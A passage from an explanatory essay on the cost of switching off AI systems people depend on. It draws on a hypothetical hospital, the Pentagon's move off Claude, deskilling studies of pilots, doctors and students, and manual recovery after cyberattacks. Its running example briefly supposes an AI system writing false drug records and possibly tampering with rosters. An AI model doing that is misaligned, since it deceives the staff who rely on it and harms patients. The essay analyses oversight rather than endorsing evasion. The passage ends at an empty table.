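Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide and act. They note that automatic limits can respond to warning signs before anyone understands the cause, which could avoid the weeks of argument. Dependence weakens this remedy too, because people will be reluctant to set a sensitive limit if an unnecessary stop causes a loss of 30 units.

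Splitting the losses between an organisation and the rest of society can delay the decision to stop, even when everybody agrees about the risk. Suppose a disaster would cause society a loss of 100 units, of which only 20 would fall on the hospital, while the hospital bears the whole loss from stopping. If that loss is 2 units, the hospital will wait until the risk reaches 10 per cent, although stopping at 2 per cent would be better for society. If it is 30 units, the hospital has no selfish reason to stop at any level of risk.

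A government that weighed everyone's losses could order the stop, which is one argument for giving it that power. But officials also listen to the people a stop would hurt and to the companies that sell the systems. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He lists society's dependence on AI and the influence of AI companies as separate obstacles that make each other worse. He rates company influence as reversible and dependence as difficult to reverse.

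### Stopping only part of it

People can usually stop part of a system and keep the rest running. The hospital could switch off drug ordering, where the pharmacist found the false records, and keep the rosters. If that did 5 units of harm and prevented the whole loss, the threshold would fall from 30 per cent to 5. If it prevented only half the loss, because the same system might also be tampering with the rosters, the threshold would still be only 10 per cent.

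Barnett considers a partial stop on a much larger scale, an agreement in which states would ban training above a certain amount of computing power but let people keep using existing AI systems. Hospitals would keep the tools they had and give up only future improvements, so the plan would avoid most of the harm of stopping a system people depend on.

A partial stop works only if the existing systems are safe enough to leave running. Barnett accepts that once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor how people use models as well as how developers train them. If rival states could not trust that monitoring, they might have to switch off all their AI chips and lose the economic benefits too. A partial stop is therefore a poor response to general distrust of the systems already in use, though it is a good one when people know which part is dangerous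 or when the danger lies in a model that nobody has built yet.

### Paying the price in an emergency

The calculation may also make people look more timid than they are. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, pundits and senior officials said that no price was too high to prevent another attack on aviation. Pluralistic (2025) recounts the security expert Bruce Schneier's reply: "Fine, just ground all civilian aircraft, forever." Nobody wanted that, but the US government had grounded civilian aircraft for about two days after the attacks. People accepted this very costly stop because they expected it to end soon, and would have refused a permanent one. Switching off an AI system for a weekend resembles the two-day grounding, while abandoning the system is closer to a permanent one.

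During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments closed schools and much of ordinary business for far longer than two days, while trying to keep food, electricity and hospitals going. This is strong evidence that societies will accept heavy losses when they are frightened enough, but weaker evidence that they would stop a system those essentials depended on.

The Pentagon's move away from Claude is a smaller case. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, and Claude was the first AI model on the military's classified networks. By 10 September 2026, a little over six months after the order, about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Michael expected to finish that month. The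 move went faster than the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had mentioned for certification. People who like a system may overestimate the harm of losing it, and so wait longer than they should to stop using it.

In October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir sells the Pentagon the Maven software that had used Claude, so he had an interest in saying this. But in March officials had described real losses. Some staff were searching large datasets by hand in Excel, and programmers were frustrated at losing Claude's coding tool.

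The Pentagon replaced one AI supplier with others, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, rather than going back to working without AI. Sankar also said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day had once taken 50 people two weeks, and that with AI one person could do it in four hours. At 40 hours a week, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, a thousand times as much. If the Pentagon ever had to stop using every supplier's models, it would need 50 planners again or would have to plan far fewer strikes. The 2026 order did not test whether it could find that many planners.

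### Making the stop cheaper in advance

An organisation can reduce its dependence on a technology before anything goes wrong. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute, and said the priority was to have several. Having several models helps little in a correlated automation failure, where systems fail together, or if people stop trusting all the suppliers at once.

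Sienicki and Sienicki recommend retaining human expertise, keeping fallback systems that don't depend on whatever has failed, and testing the procedures for switching to them. They also warn that redundancy can make a dangerous process harder to stop, because there are more copies to interrupt. The hospital should keep a second way of making rosters rather than a second copy of the same AI system.

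*The enrichment paradox* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much regular practice might help. In its mathematical model of people working with highly capable AI, doing 20 per cent of tasks without AI preserves 92 per cent more human capability than the baseline. The model also implies that if a society has delegated a skill completely and the AI then disappears, policy alone cannot recover the skill. These findings come from equations rather than observations of workplaces, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the results suggest that preparation works much better while some people can still do the job.

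Preparation is therefore a strong reply to Kaczynski, who described a drift that nobody resisted. But it costs money every year, and its main benefit comes only in a year when somebody has to stop the system. In the invented example, keeping the clerks in practice saves the hospital 28 units in such a year. If managers put the chance of needing to stop at 1 per cent a year, the average saving is only 0.28 units a year, and they may well decide that the clerks' wages cost more. This average leaves out the benefit of being able to stop earlier, much of which would go to people outside the hospital.

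## Do people keep the skills to do the work themselves?

Roster clerks who only approve a system's proposals may lose the skill of building a roster, which they will need most when the system stops. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in automated industrial plants and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that automation takes practice away from the people who have to step in when it fails.

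When a designer thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible, the operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These often include taking over in an emergency. The operators rarely control the plant themselves, and when they do, something has probably gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. They therefore need more skill than average to take over, but they have had less practice than the operators of the old manual plant.

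An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. This makes it hard to tell whether the plant or the operator is causing the swings. Knowledge also fades without use, as it does with a school subject that someone hasn't thought about since passing the exam.

Watching the machine is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when hardly anything changes. People who only watch also lack a detailed picture of where the work stands. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Even a skilled hospital clerk who has to take over the rosters at 10.20 on a Monday doesn't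 get that time to prepare.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or training them on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Operators at one plant had found their own way to keep their skills, switching the process to manual during the night shift when no manager was present. Most managers would rather pay for training, and operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they see so few real emergencies.

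### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Bainbridge's paper was an argument, with no new experiment. Three decades later, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at a NASA research centre. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, nearly three-quarters of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer. This computer holds the planned route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it to each point in turn. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted errors large enough to matter, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

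In one test, 16 pilots flew by hand, without the autopilot or the display that shows which way to move the controls. During the arrival, they went off course once and missed their altitude five times, each out of 48 attempts. The researchers judged their hand-flying skills a little rusty but largely intact, although only two of the pilots said they practised flying this way even sometimes.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the computer. Only one completed an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (breaking off a landing and climbing away) without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where they should have broken off the landing, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Nearly all the pilots could still tune the radio beacons and fly to one. They made mistakes when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

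The researchers also gave the pilots faulty instruments and secretly disabled the warnings that normally signal a fault. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 still followed it away from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off.

Nobody had tested these 16 pilots earlier in their careers, so the results cannot show how much skill each had lost. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that provides some of the missing evidence. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to a good standard, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost a significant amount of their mental skill, which matches the pattern among the airline pilots.

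About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigational errors. Pilots who follow along while the computer navigates may keep their skill better, but inattentive people may also simply navigate badly. Either way, the results are discouraging for offices and hospitals. An AI system that schedules nurses or reviews prescriptions takes over mental work, such as keeping track of a situation and noticing what doesn't fit, and very little of the kind of manual work that the pilots remembered how to do.

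### Doctors with the AI switched off

Medicine offers a more direct test, because clinics have introduced AI tools recently enough for researchers to compare doctors' work before and after. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools raise this rate in many trials by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

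Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. Afterwards the tool was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average, so long experience did not obviously protect them.

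The comparison was not randomised, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme around the same time, in January 2022. The clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, against 795 in the earlier one. Different patients or busier doctors could have lowered the detection rate. Even with the tool switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months before. That difference could be due to chance, but a loss of unaided skill would not explain it. They found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

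*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

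| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | Later, with AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI tool than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues, who include Yuichi Mori from the Polish study, suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using the tool. A doctor who expects help tomorrow might look less carefully today without having lost the skill. A hospital that abandoned its AI tool would be in the same position as the Norwegian groups, whose results are more hopeful.

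The trial is too small to rule out a modest loss. For experienced doctors, its results are compatible with odds of finding a polyp between 24 per cent lower and 12 per cent higher than at the start. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, also suggests that doctors keep their skills. It covers 4,712 examinations over three years at a hospital that put AI in half its examination rooms, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. In a December 2025 reply to critics, Budzyń and two colleagues described their Polish study as a way of generating hypotheses.

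One group of those critics, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), objected to the word "deskilling" and proposed "skill reallocation" instead, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. When a tool reliably marks polyps, doctors may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth, which may be better for the patient. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that this becomes unsafe if hospitals do not preserve the skills they would need without the tool, and they recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Reallocation offers little reassurance to somebody who plans to switch the AI off, because the new skills may be useless without the ability to spot polyps.

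### Students who never learned it

The pilots and the experienced doctors had mastered their work before a machine took over part of it. Students who use AI while still learning may not reach that point. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that tested this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group had only textbooks and notes, a second had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which withheld direct answers. All the students then sat an exam without AI.

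*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with GPT Base did 48 per cent better than the textbook group during practice and 17 per cent worse in the exam. Bastani and colleagues think these students used GPT-4 as a "crutch". The tutor version largely removed the harm. Both programs ran on the same model, so the damage came from giving students the answers. A designer can prevent much of it by making students do the work.

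The 17 per cent gap after four sessions is evidence about learning, and only indirectly about forgetting. The students with GPT Base learned less from the practice than their classmates did, but they probably had not lost much that they already knew.

Later work mostly supports both halves of the result. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* analyses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and finds that students spent less time on mathematics problems and learned less from them. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the study relies on differences in how easily ChatGPT could do a problem and how closely the student was supervised. It also describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which AI help improved people's mathematics and reading but made them give up sooner and do worse once it was gone.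 By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that students learned more with AI that teachers had designed to help them learn. An organisation could use such tools, while they are still running, to train people to do the work without AI.

### A model of skill and delegation

None of these studies lasted long enough to show what happens to a whole profession that leaves its work to AI for decades. *The enrichment paradox*, by the electrical engineers Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, tries to work it out with two equations. One describes how fast people's skill changes:

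d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The other describes how fast they hand work over to AI:

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *H* | Human skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full) |
| *D* | Share of the work that people delegate to AI, from 0 to 1 |
| *t* | Time |
| α | How fast people learn by doing the work |
| β | How fast they forget when AI does it |
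| ε | A small allowance for learning from scratch, set at 0.01 |
| *K* | The AI's capability, where 1 equals a human expert |
| γ | How readily people delegate when the AI is better than they are |
| δ | Strength of social pressure to delegate |
| *D̄* | Average delegation among everybody else |

In the skill equation, people learn faster if they still do much of the work (1 − *D*), have room to improve (1 − *H*) and already have some skill to build on (*H* + ε). They forget in proportion to how much they know and how much they delegate. With the paper's standard values of 0.05 for α and 0.03 for β, somebody with a skill of 0.8 who delegates a tenth of the work gains about 0.005 per unit of time. If the same person delegates half the work, skill falls by about 0.008. The delegation equation adds to this loss, because people have more reason to delegate as their skill falls further below the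 AI's.

Park, Kim and Han simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some randomness, and varied the AI's capability, *K*. When *K* was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, 0.16 when *K* was 0.90 and 0.05 when *K* was 0.95. Skill fell most steeply near *K* = 0.85, which they call a critical threshold. Changing the other settings moves this threshold between roughly 0.82 and 0.92. The two equations have no such threshold without the randomness. People who begin with full skill and no delegation can then stay that way until *K* reaches 1, whereas chance fluctuations in the simulation push them out of that state at lower values of *K*.

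The 92 per cent gain from doing a fifth of the work without AI comes from the same simulation, in which skill rose from 0.159 to 0.305 at a *K* of 0.90. People who spent one day in five without AI would therefore still have less than a third of full skill. Reaching half took two days in five. The model suggests that regular practice helps, but gives little reason to think one day a week is enough.

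The model also covers Van de Sande's point about reallocation. In a version with two skills, people could put the time AI saved them on one skill into the other, and their total skill rose slightly. Once the AI was good at both, both skills collapsed.

### Checking the threshold and the recovery time

Park, Kim and Han compared real AI systems with the threshold by dividing each model's scores on four tests (general knowledge, programming, medicine and law) by the scores of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 with a lower estimate of its bar exam result. GPT-4o reached 0.94 in May 2024. By the paper's table, AI passed the threshold in 2023, or in 2024 at the latest, and today's models are far stronger than either.

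The paper does not state how long a step of the simulation lasts, so it is unclear whether the predicted collapse is late. If a step were a week, the 200 steps since GPT-4's release would end in January 2027, and professions that rely on such models should already have lost most of their skill. The colonoscopy studies show nothing so drastic, although they concern a narrower kind of AI. If a step were a month, the 200 steps would not end for more than a decade. The prediction is hard to refute without a date, and Park, Kim and Han say that the threshold is a hypothesis from the model rather than an established fact.

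The claim that matters most for switching AI off is that people could hardly recover a skill after losing it completely. The paper gives a recovery time of about 1/(αε), or 100/α when ε is 0.01. Its own equation gives a much shorter one. If people stop using AI, *D* is 0, the forgetting term disappears, and what remains is

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*).

This is positive for any skill below 1, so skill always comes back eventually. Solving the equation for somebody who starts with none gives the time to reach a skill of *H*, where ln is the natural logarithm:

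*t* = [ln((*H* + ε)/ε) − ln(1 − *H*)] / [α(1 + ε)].

For half of full skill, the part in the first brackets is ln 51 + ln 2, or about 4.63, and the equation gives a time of about 4.6/α. The paper's figure is 22 times as long. For example, with an α of 0.05, the equation gives 92 units of time, while the paper gives 2,000.

The mistake seems to be assuming that people keep learning at the speed they start at. In the model, a complete beginner gains only 0.0005 per unit of time, but someone with a skill of 0.1 learns about ten times as fast. Even at the beginner's speed, reaching half of full skill would take 1,000 units. A check on different values of ε in the same paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, which agrees with the equation if skill starts at 0.01 instead of zero.

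Converting these units into years requires a guess, because Park, Kim and Han do not say what unit their standard α is in. They fitted forgetting rates per session, per week and per month in different fields.

| α | If one unit is | Time to regain half of full skill | Time by the paper's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | a week | 1.8 years | 38 years |
| 0.05 | a month | 7.6 years | 167 years |
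| 0.05 | a year | 92 years | 2,000 years |
| 0.013 | a year | 352 years | 7,700 years |

The paper warns that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. When the equation is solved correctly, only the bottom row supports this. The α of 0.013 in that row comes from fitting the model to the mathematics scores of 15-year-olds in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using each country's internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. Almost all of that period was before ChatGPT. The paper gives no unit for this α either, though a year would be natural for such data.

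The figure cannot describe how fast people learn when somebody teaches them, though it may describe how slowly national averages change. At that rate, a child who began school knowing no mathematics would need about 350 years to get halfway to full skill, yet the model's scale puts the average 15-year-old in 2003 at 0.64, already past halfway.

The evidence for the forgetting rates is also weak. Park, Kim and Han assume that pilots lost 38 per cent of their capability over 20 years. That figure appears to come from the six pilots out of 16 who flew the wrong heading. Only one of the same 16 had trouble flying to a radio beacon, which would have suggested a loss of 6 per cent. For education, they treat the Turkish students' 17 per cent gap as forgetting. Their medical figure comes from the fall in Polish detection rates, but the Norwegian doctors showed no such fall.

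### Rusty skill and skill that nobody learned

The model uses one number, *H*, both for a pilot who has not navigated by hand for ten years and for somebody who has never sat in a cockpit. The difference matters to an organisation that has just switched off its AI, because the pilot is rusty and may need some practice and a few corrections, while the newcomer needs a full course of training and somebody to give it.

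In the model, people who keep even a little skill recover much faster than people who have lost it all. With an α of 0.05, a person who starts from nothing takes 92 units to reach half of full skill. Someone who still has a tenth of full skill takes 42, and someone with a quarter takes 21. The real difference is probably larger, because the equation doesn't account for people relearning things faster than they first learned them.

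In colonoscopy, the Norwegian doctors with long experience returned to unaided work at about their old level, without special retraining. Pedersen and colleagues cite an estimate that a trainee needs about 325 colonoscopies on men, or 539 on women, to find adenomas adequately often. In a letter printed beside van de Sande's, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees who learn with AI may never develop an expert's way of searching the bowel, because they will look for the tool's markings instead of polyps. Seven less experienced doctors in Norway got no worse, which is mildly reassuring, but all had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

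Casner and colleagues gave a similar warning about their encouraging findings on hand-flying. All their pilots had practised it thoroughly in early training, and the researchers wrote that the findings may no longer hold if airlines train new pilots less in it. Bainbridge had seen the same danger in control rooms, because the people who monitored the first automated plants had once run them by hand and their successors would not have.

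Skills can fade within months, as they did for the pilots whom Mengelkoch and colleagues kept from flying. How quickly a workforce loses its trained people depends on how quickly they leave. Suppose a fifth of a hospital's clerks leave each year, and their replacements learn only to approve the system's proposals. After five years a third of the clerks would know how to build a roster, and after ten years about a tenth. In a profession with 40-year careers and steady recruitment, three-quarters of the people who learned the work without AI would still be there after ten years. Clerical work could therefore lose its trained people much sooner than medicine, though it is also much quicker to teach.

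Losing the first experienced workers matters less than losing the last, as long as those who remain can teach. Suppose every experienced clerk can train three others each month, and the new clerks can then do the same. A region that starts with 25 experienced clerks could have 400 after two months. If it starts with one, it could have 256 after four months and over 1,000 after five. With none, it would have to reconstruct the job from old rosters and written rules, if anyone had kept them. For a skill that takes two years to teach, four rounds of training would take eight years. No essential service could wait that long, so for slow skills the number of people already trained at the switch-off matters far more than how fast they can teach.

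Most people who did their jobs before AI and are still of working age are at worst out of practice, like the first generation of machine-minders Bainbridge described. A hospital that switched off its rostering system this year could still call a clerk who used to build the rosters. In fifteen years, that clerk may have retired, and their replacement may never have built one.

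## What happened when organisations went back to manual work?

Organisations sometimes have to quickly find people who can do the work manually, usually because an attacker has disabled their computers. The best-documented of these organisations kept some kind of service going. In one respect, their task was harder than giving up only AI, because their staff often lost email, databases and spreadsheets too, and had to use phones and paper.

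### Closing the breakers by hand

At about 3.30 pm on 23 December 2015, operators at a power company in western Ukraine saw the cursors on their screens moving by themselves. Intruders had taken over the control software and were opening circuit breakers, the large switches that cut off power at a substation. Within about half an hour they had attacked two more companies. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the attacks affected more than 50 substations and left about 225,000 customers without electricity. The US government blames Russian state hackers, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

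The intruders also tried to stop the companies from recovering. They wiped computers, arranged for backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded a call centre with thousands of fake calls. They corrupted the built-in software of the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, which ruined the devices. As SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) points out, operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even if they had got their computers back.

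The companies took their control systems offline, sent crews to close the breakers by hand, and restored power within six hours. E&E News reports that the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times. Suzanne Spaulding, then an undersecretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited the "folks who got in trucks and knew where to go". The crews may not have had to remember an old method, because driving to substations and working on the equipment was probably part of their ordinary job.

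Getting remote control back took far longer. More than two months later, the companies were still operating the substations by hand. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, explain that the companies did not trust their networks enough to go back to normal. Local crews had already turned the power back on when a US government team travelled to Ukraine to investigate and share what it learned. The attack left ruined devices, wiped computers and months of extra work.

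The companies were also lucky. Kyiv's average temperature in December is about −2°C, but on the day of the attack much of the country was above 10°C. In a normal December, people could not have gone without power for as long. Many Ukrainians were also used to power cuts, and hospitals kept backup generators. SANS and E-ISAC rate the overall effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because few of the country's customers lost power, and only for some hours.

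### Norsk Hydro without its network

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, suffered a ransomware attack on 19 March 2019. Ransomware is a program that encrypts an organisation's files and demands payment for the key. A worker at an operations centre in Hungary took two hours to realise what was happening, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. He then followed a written procedure and took the company's entire network offline. By that time the attackers had disabled 500 servers and 2,700 PCs. So most employees lost their computers because Hydro had cut off its own network, which makes this case unusually close to a deliberate switch-off.

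The effect on Hydro varied with what each part of the company made. Its power plants, bauxite mines and alumina refineries ran normally. Its smelters and rolling mills did too, but they needed more manual work. *Ransomware taught key lessons*, a feature from the Norwegian safety regulator Havtil, says it helped that Hydro had kept its factories' systems separate from its office computers.

The worst-hit division was Extruded Solutions, which pushes hot aluminium through shaped holes, called dies, to make parts such as window frames. Two days after the attack, it was running at about half its normal capacity and supplying some customers from stock, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attacks March 21*. After three and a half weeks it had reached 85 to 90 per cent, though with many workarounds, and billing was still late (*Update on cyber attack April 12*, 2019).

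At the division's plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, workers could still run the presses but did not know what to make. Hydro had more than 50,000 dies, and workers relied on software to identify which one to take off the shelf for each order. Staff phoned customers and asked them to text their orders or send them to personal email accounts. Michael Hammer, the plant manager, who had worked there for 25 years, set up some old computers from storage to print the orders. He bought almost every printer in the local Staples and had idle salespeople put on safety gear and carry the printed orders to the presses. He also pulled an old fax machine out of a closet to get payment details from suppliers, so those who still had one got paid first.

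Some of the skill Norsk Hydro needed for manual work came from retired employees. At its plant in Magnor, east of Oslo, pensioners who lived nearby came back to help print and sort orders. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, says the retired volunteers knew the old paper system. Briggs was writing for Microsoft, whose specialists provided much of the outside help. One of them spent three weeks in Hungary getting a large plant running again.

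Hydro refused to pay the ransom and rebuilt its computers from backups. Three weeks after the attack, it still had only four working PCs in the United States. Hydro's *Fourth quarter 2019 firm response in weak markets* estimated the loss for 2019 at 650 to 750 million Norwegian kroner, and the company has since put the total at around 800 million. Briggs gives nearly $71 million. Insurance covered 187 million kroner of the loss in the last quarter of 2019. By an early estimate, the first full week cost 300 to 350 million kroner, so roughly two-fifths of the loss came before the improvised methods were working well.

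### A unit that came almost to a stop

Manual work was not enough at first to keep one part of Extruded Solutions running. A week after the attack, three of the division's four units were producing at 70 to 80 per cent. The fourth, Building Systems, which supplies aluminium for windows, doors and façades, was "almost at a standstill", according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26*. By the next morning, it was running at about 20 per cent of capacity (Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27*).

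The likely reason is that it had lost its order information. A rival manufacturer told Argus, a news service for commodity markets, that Hydro could not ship metal because it no longer had customers' order numbers and addresses. A smelter makes much the same metal every day and can carry on without new instructions, but a business that makes many different parts to order has to know who wants which part, in what size and by when. If that list is stored only on the computer, skilled workers with working machines have nothing to do until somebody rebuilds the list. Cressona rebuilt its list by phoning customers, which is easier for a plant with a few large customers than for one with thousands of small ones.

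An organisation that switches off its AI could have the same trouble. The hospital in the earlier example might find a clerk who can build a roster, but the clerk would still need to know who is on leave.

### Hospitals stayed open, but more patients died

In 2021 a ransomware attack disrupted a group of four American hospitals for a month. The American Hospital Association's *Study documents regional impact hospital ransomware attacks* (2023) reports that two neighbouring hospitals had more emergency patients, longer waits and more stroke cases during the attack. HIPAA Journal describes what appears to be the same attack, in California, and reports that emergency visits nearby rose by 15 per cent. The neighbouring hospitals were the outside help in this case, and their own patients waited longer as a result.

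After a cyberattack on a hospital, doctors and nurses do the manual work on top of their usual jobs. SecureWorld (2024) reports that staff carry laboratory results by hand, nurses cannot monitor patients remotely, and care teams may not know which drugs a patient takes or is allergic to. It also reports that emergency departments lose about 40 per cent of their revenue in the first week.

Few hospitals can count on their staff having experience with paper records. Raphel (2024) reports in *Slothful Sabotage* that nearly all American healthcare providers now use only electronic records, following a 2009 law. An older nurse may remember keeping paper charts, but many younger ones have probably used them only in drills, if at all.

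The best measurements of harm to patients come from studies of many hospitals. The health economist Hannah Neprash and two colleagues linked a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) reports their finding that the number of patients fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 per cent. If 3 in every 100 such patients would normally have died, that means about 4 in 100 did. HIPAA Journal reports another study in which emergency visits and admissions took longer to return to normal, eight weeks on average.

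Studying patients who were already in hospital when an attack began is a sensible way to measure the harm. Ambulances take some patients elsewhere during an attack, so those who arrive may be more or less ill than usual. The patients already on the wards were admitted before anybody knew there would be an attack, so a change in who arrived cannot explain why more of them died. The rise in deaths is strong evidence that giving less treatment harmed patients, even though some hospital treatment does little good.

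Output figures don't count deaths, so a hospital that treats a fifth fewer patients for a week can seem to be coping about as well as Hydro's extrusion plants did. Other harm may never be recorded, because an attack can also disable the systems that hospitals use to track patients' care, as Jeff Tully, who worked on the study of the neighbouring hospitals, told Michigan Public (2023).

### A brewer and several airports in 2025

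Asahi, Japan's largest brewer, found encrypted files on its network after a disruption at about 7 am on 29 September 2025. BeverageDaily's *Asahi profit dips after Japan cyberattack, Europe weather woes* (2026) reports that the attacker had got in about ten days earlier. The company lost the system that handled all its orders and shipments in Japan. Red Hot Cyber's *Asahi Group under hacker attack* (2025) reports that two days later employees began visiting customers and writing their orders on paper, and that the first of these orders went out that Friday. Asahi temporarily stopped taking new alcohol orders so that staff could concentrate on existing ones. Other orders came by phone and fax, and the manual work took a great deal of time but no rare skills.

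Six Asahi factories were making drinks again within about a week of the cyberattack. But Insurance Journal's *Japan's Asahi Aims to Restore Logistics by February Following Cyberattack* (2025) reports that October sales at the company's three main businesses in Japan were 10 to 40 per cent lower than a year before, and that it expected to need more than four months to restore its logistics. Asahi did not publish its accounts for the nine months to September until the following March, according to Just Drinks. Hydro's accounts were late too. Both companies found it easier to get goods moving again than to restore their records.

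Asahi's beer business lost less than a tenth of its revenue that October, although it was shipping only about 10 per cent of its usual range of products, according to Just Food's *Asahi reports double digit sales declines after cyberattack*. The Star's *Japan cyberattack cripples Asahi operations, lifts rival brewers* (2025) includes a spokesperson's figure that puts total shipments at 10 per cent of normal, but this probably refers to the same cut in the range, since such a large fall in shipments would be hard to reconcile with the sales. Staff concentrated on a few popular beers such as Super Dry, so each handwritten order had fewer lines to fill in and check. Drinkers who could not get an Asahi beer could buy something else, and the beer sales of Kirin, a rival, rose 19 per cent.

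Ten days before Asahi's trouble began, an attack on Collins Aerospace, an American supplier, disabled check-in and boarding software at several European airports. Staff at Brussels could only check in and board passengers by hand, and Berlin's airport operators cut their own connections to the system, according to Michigan Public's *Cyberattack disrupts check-in systems at major European airports* (2025). By late the next morning, airlines had cancelled nearly 30 flights at Brussels, Berlin and London Heathrow (The Nation (Thailand)'s *European airports hit by cyberattack, delays set to continue into Sunday*). That Sunday, Heathrow said the vast majority of its flights were operating (Bloomberg Government's *Europe Air Travel Snarls Continue After Cyberattack* (2025)).

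Brussels had a harder time. Until 29 September, when the airport began to install a replacement system from Collins, about 10 per cent of its flights did not run, according to *Collins Aerospace cyberattack* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Staff had kept most flights going for ten days, but they could not bring the airport back to normal without Collins, whose software had failed in the first place.

### How people kept services going

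| Case | Service at its lowest | Who did the manual work | How long the disruption lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
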